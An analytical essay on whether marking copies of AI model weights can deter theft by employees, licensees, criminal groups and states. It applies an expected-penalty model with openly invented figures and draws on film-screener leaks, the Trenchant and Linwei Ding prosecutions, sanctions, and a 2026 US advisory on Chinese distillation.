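Tracing can deter a thief only if the thief expects it to work and has something to lose. It would probably discourage some employees and licensees, since a company that hopes to license the developer's next model has a lot to lose. It would have almost no effect on a state's decision to steal, because an intelligence service that plans to run stolen weights on a closed network risks very little.

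### What each kind of thief stands to lose

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people weigh the gain from a crime against its expected penalty. For stolen weights, the expected penalty is a product of four factors:

expected penalty = F × I × R × P

F is the chance that somebody finds the stolen model, I is the chance that investigators then identify which copy it came from, and R is the chance that someone then holds the thief responsible. P is the penalty, with prison and lost business converted into money. Marking the copies raises only I directly.

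All the numbers in this table are invented. Marks are assumed to raise the chance of identifying the copy from 10 to 80 per cent for every kind of thief.

| Thief | Model found (F) | Thief held responsible (R) | Penalty (P) | Gain | Expected penalty, unmarked copies | Expected penalty, marked copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 50% | 40% | $5m | $1m | $0.1m | $0.8m |
| Licensee | 30% | 90% | $20m | $2m | $0.5m | $4.3m |
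| Criminal group | 60% | 5% | $10m | $5m | $0.03m | $0.2m |
| State service | 2% | 50% | $200m | $500m | $0.2m | $1.6m |

Marks make every expected penalty eight times as large, but they change only the licensee's decision. Identification is the most important factor for a licensee because the owner already has its name, address and signed contract, and so has little left to prove once the mark identifies the licensee's copy.

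When the thief is an employee, the biggest obstacle to punishment is usually proving who was responsible, because several people could read the same copy. If better access logs raised the chance of proving it from 40 to 60 per cent, the expected penalty would rise to $1.2 million, which would make the theft unprofitable.

Establishing who was responsible matters even more when the thief is a criminal group. The mark would normally identify the company that the group robbed, and the group itself may be anonymous and abroad. Even if the police convicted the group every time investigators identified the copy, the expected penalty would be $4.8 million, slightly less than the gain.

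The state is protected mainly because nobody is likely to find the model. But on these numbers, the penalty is also too small for any improvement in tracing to deter the state. Even if the owner were certain to find the model, identify the copy and prove who took it, the state would lose $200 million and keep something worth $500 million.

### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening already long sentences achieves little. Real offenders therefore don't seem to fit Becker's formula, in which doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of being caught.

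Two American studies illustrate the difference. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok found that daily crime in Washington fell by about 7 per cent when terrorism alerts put more police on the streets. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending among young offenders in Florida fell by only about 2 per cent when they turned 18 and became subject to much longer sentences.

This is encouraging for tracing, because it makes a thief more likely to be caught. But most of the research concerns street crime, and people who commit it have some idea of how often the police catch someone. Thefts of model weights are so rare that a potential thief has almost no basis for estimating the risk. Deterrence depends on the risk people believe they face, so a secret mark won't deter thieves who have never heard of it.

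An owner should therefore tell every recipient that its copy carries a mark, without saying where. Keeping the location secret may help, because recipients who combine their copies to remove the marks can't be sure that the result no longer identifies them.

### Marked films and pay television

Film studios have traced leaked copies to individual recipients for more than 20 years. Before the Oscars, they send voters advance copies of films, called screeners. For the 2004 awards, they marked each copy, and the Academy asked its members to promise in writing to protect their copies. That January, *Something's Gotta Give* appeared online, and its mark led to Carmine Caridi, an actor and Academy member. He had been sending screeners to an acquaintance in Illinois, who copied them.

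The Academy expelled Caridi, and a court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000. The trace was nearly ideal because it identified the copy, the recipient and the person he had passed it to. Caridi said he had taken no money, so he had risked his membership for very little. He may not have thought about the odds of being caught, in which case marking the copies could not have deterred him.

Marked film screeners continued to leak. When *The Hateful Eight* appeared online in December 2015, the mark reportedly led to a copy addressed to a film executive, who said he had never handled the disc. Nobody knows how many more screeners would have leaked without the marks, so these cases can't show whether marking deterred anyone. The Academy eventually stopped allowing discs and moved its members to a streaming site, which suggests it didn't think marks alone were enough.

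Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced "traitor tracing" in 1994, with pay television as their main example. Subscribers need a key to unscramble the broadcast, and the researchers showed how a broadcaster could give out different keys and work out whose keys were in a pirate decoder. Some broadcasters now also put an invisible mark in the pictures each subscriber receives. If a pirate service is showing a live match, the broadcaster can read the mark and cut off the account that supplied the pictures.

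The penalty is small, but it can arrive before the match ends. If 500 viewers each pay $10 for a match, a pirate service can easily replace a $50 subscription and treat the lost account as a business expense. Cutting off the account works mainly by interrupting the pirate's supply during the 90 minutes when the match is most valuable. A developer can't interrupt the supply of a model once its weights have been stolen or leaked, and the model may stay valuable for months.

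### An executive who knew the FBI was looking

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a company that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight of the company's tools and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. He took no AI models, but his case is a good test of deterrence because he knew an investigation was under way.

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of the company's tools, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Trenchant confirmed that a component of one of its products was on sale abroad but couldn't tell who had taken it. Williams oversaw the internal inquiry, and the company fired another employee, who denied stealing anything.

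Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports that Williams removed information that pointed to him or the company before sending the tools. He later recognised some of his code in a South Korean broker's possession, but still sold at least one more tool. In June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract, then delivered the code days before meeting FBI agents to discuss the thefts.

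Agents confronted him with their evidence that August, and he confessed. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and other property, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

A crude calculation suggests that a longer sentence might have made little difference. Williams earned more than $775,000 in 2024, so 87 months in prison would cost him about $5.6 million in pay, and the $1.3 million forfeiture brings the total to about $6.9 million. The broker had paid him about $1.3 million, so on money alone the sales would have looked worthwhile if he put his chance of conviction below 19 per cent. The nine-year sentence prosecutors wanted would have lowered that threshold only to 16 per cent. He probably thought his chance of conviction was lower than that while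 he was supervising the inquiry.

### One year in prison for Google's AI secrets

Under US law, each count of trade-secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, while each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years and a $5 million fine, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

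That requirement decided most of the case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The case did not involve model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and founded another.

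In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of each crime. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved the link to the Chinese government. He called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

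The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* recounts that Google itself detected and reported the copying by Ding, its former engineer, so it didn't need a watermark to find him. Investigators knew what he had taken, but the penalty was still modest. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Someone who stole weights could make the same argument, because the developer would still have its model.

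Other thieves have received different sentences. Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving car project, got 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. An engineer who stole missile-detection technology got 46 months, according to the department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. A potential thief could hardly predict the penalty when sentences vary this much, which may be another reason severity deters so little.

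The process is also slow. More than four years passed between Ding's first thefts and his sentence. A model stolen at the start of such a case would probably be obsolete by the end.

A licensee can face a quicker penalty, because a developer doesn't need a court's permission to refuse to license it the next model. The licensee's existing copy would keep working, but every few months it would fall further behind the models that competitors use. This threat is weaker if another developer offers an equally good model. It also depends on whether the developer is willing to lose a customer, and Mistral announced no penalty for the customer whose employee leaked its model.

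### Sanctions on foreign buyers and backers

Lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thief or the beneficiary is overseas, as Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* points out. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, gives the US government another option. According to the text on GovInfo, it requires the president to impose at least five sanctions on foreign entities named in a report to Congress, chosen from a list that includes blocking their property.

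The government first used the law on 24 February 2026, the day Williams was sentenced. It sanctioned Operation Zero, its Russian owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding: the company he had founded, an investment firm called MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus funds and a business owned by one of those funds. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

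Sanctions can therefore reach the buyers and backers of stolen technology as well as the thief. The government imposed them on Ding's network even though a judge had found no proof that he meant to help the Chinese state. A venture fund that wants American investors now has a reason to ask founders where their technology came from, but a broker that sells mainly to the Russian government has less to lose. It is too early to tell whether either set of sanctions has discouraged anyone.

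### Naming six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American AI models through large-scale distillation. No weights were taken, so this is only an indirect test of tracing. But it shows how companies and a government respond when investigators publicly name those they think are responsible.

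The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the agencies' accusations as unusually specific. The agencies said DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. They accused Moonshot of collecting millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and Z.AI of gathering billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. They also said the companies had disguised their requests, for example by using fraudulent accounts and intermediaries that hid their origin. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

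They were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, saying only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Account records may show which company asked the questions but are unlikely to show what officials in Beijing knew. Outsiders also can't check most of the accusations without the American developers' logs.

China rejected the U.S. distillation allegations within two days. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar response from the foreign ministry. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's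 requests for comment.

There is little sign that being named changed the companies' behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the agencies describe activity by Z.AI up to the middle of 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) recounts that in October Anthropic reported more industrial-scale attempts and introduced new technical defences. Zhou adds that by mid-October the United States had not put any of the accused companies on its Entity List over distillation, so the accusation had carried no formal penalty.

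In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Many of those documents were probably written before September, so the review doesn't measure the effect of the accusations. It does suggest a strong motive to continue distilling American models, since this helps China offset its limited access to chips.

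The companies seem to have more reason to fear losing access than being named. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the US government and American developers were clamping down on the methods these companies had relied on. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing access. That delay would occur whether or not the company feared being caught.

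### Denial, private use and copies that nobody can recall

China's response to the distillation accusations suggests that a state accused of stealing weights would deny it and lose little by doing so. The state could also hide its role by receiving the weights from a private company, since a court may find no proof of a link to the government, as in Ding's case. A mark would not help much here, because it identifies the stolen copy but not who has it now.

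Tracing also comes too late to recover the weights. If an employee sold a model to five buyers, convicting the employee would leave all five with working copies. The conviction might discourage other employees, but only if the developer made the case public, which it may be reluctant to do.

Marks could make stolen models harder to find, because a thief who knows about them has a reason to keep the model private. If this lowers the chance of finding the licensee's leaked copy from 30 to 10 per cent, the expected penalty falls from $4.3 million to $1.4 million. That is less than the $2 million gain, so the leak becomes profitable again. But a model is usually worth less to a thief who can't openly sell it or offer it as a service. If secrecy halved the gain to $1 million, the licensee would still be better off keeping to the contract. Even if the theft went ahead, fewer people would get the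 model than if the thief had posted it online.

States would mostly use stolen weights in private, so marks are unlikely to change how they behave. They could still lose out if the owner learns where its security failed. Suppose a state service has recruited an engineer and expects to steal five models through that person, each worth $500 million. If the owner traces the first theft to the engineer's server and stops the leak, the service loses four future models worth $2 billion. With a 2 per cent chance that someone finds the stolen model and an 80 per cent chance of then identifying the copy, the expected loss is $32 million. That is 20 times the expected penalty in the table, and it doesn't depend on the owner proving which country was responsible. The service would still go ahead with the first theft, but might not get the other four models.

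Identifying a leaker in time to prevent further leaks may be a better reason for an owner to mark copies than deterrence. Trenchant learned in October 2024 that it had a leak, but it had not identified Williams as the source, so he was still able to deliver another tool eight months later. A mark in the stolen code might have shown which copy he had used, if it had survived his attempts to remove identifying information and someone other than Williams had read it.
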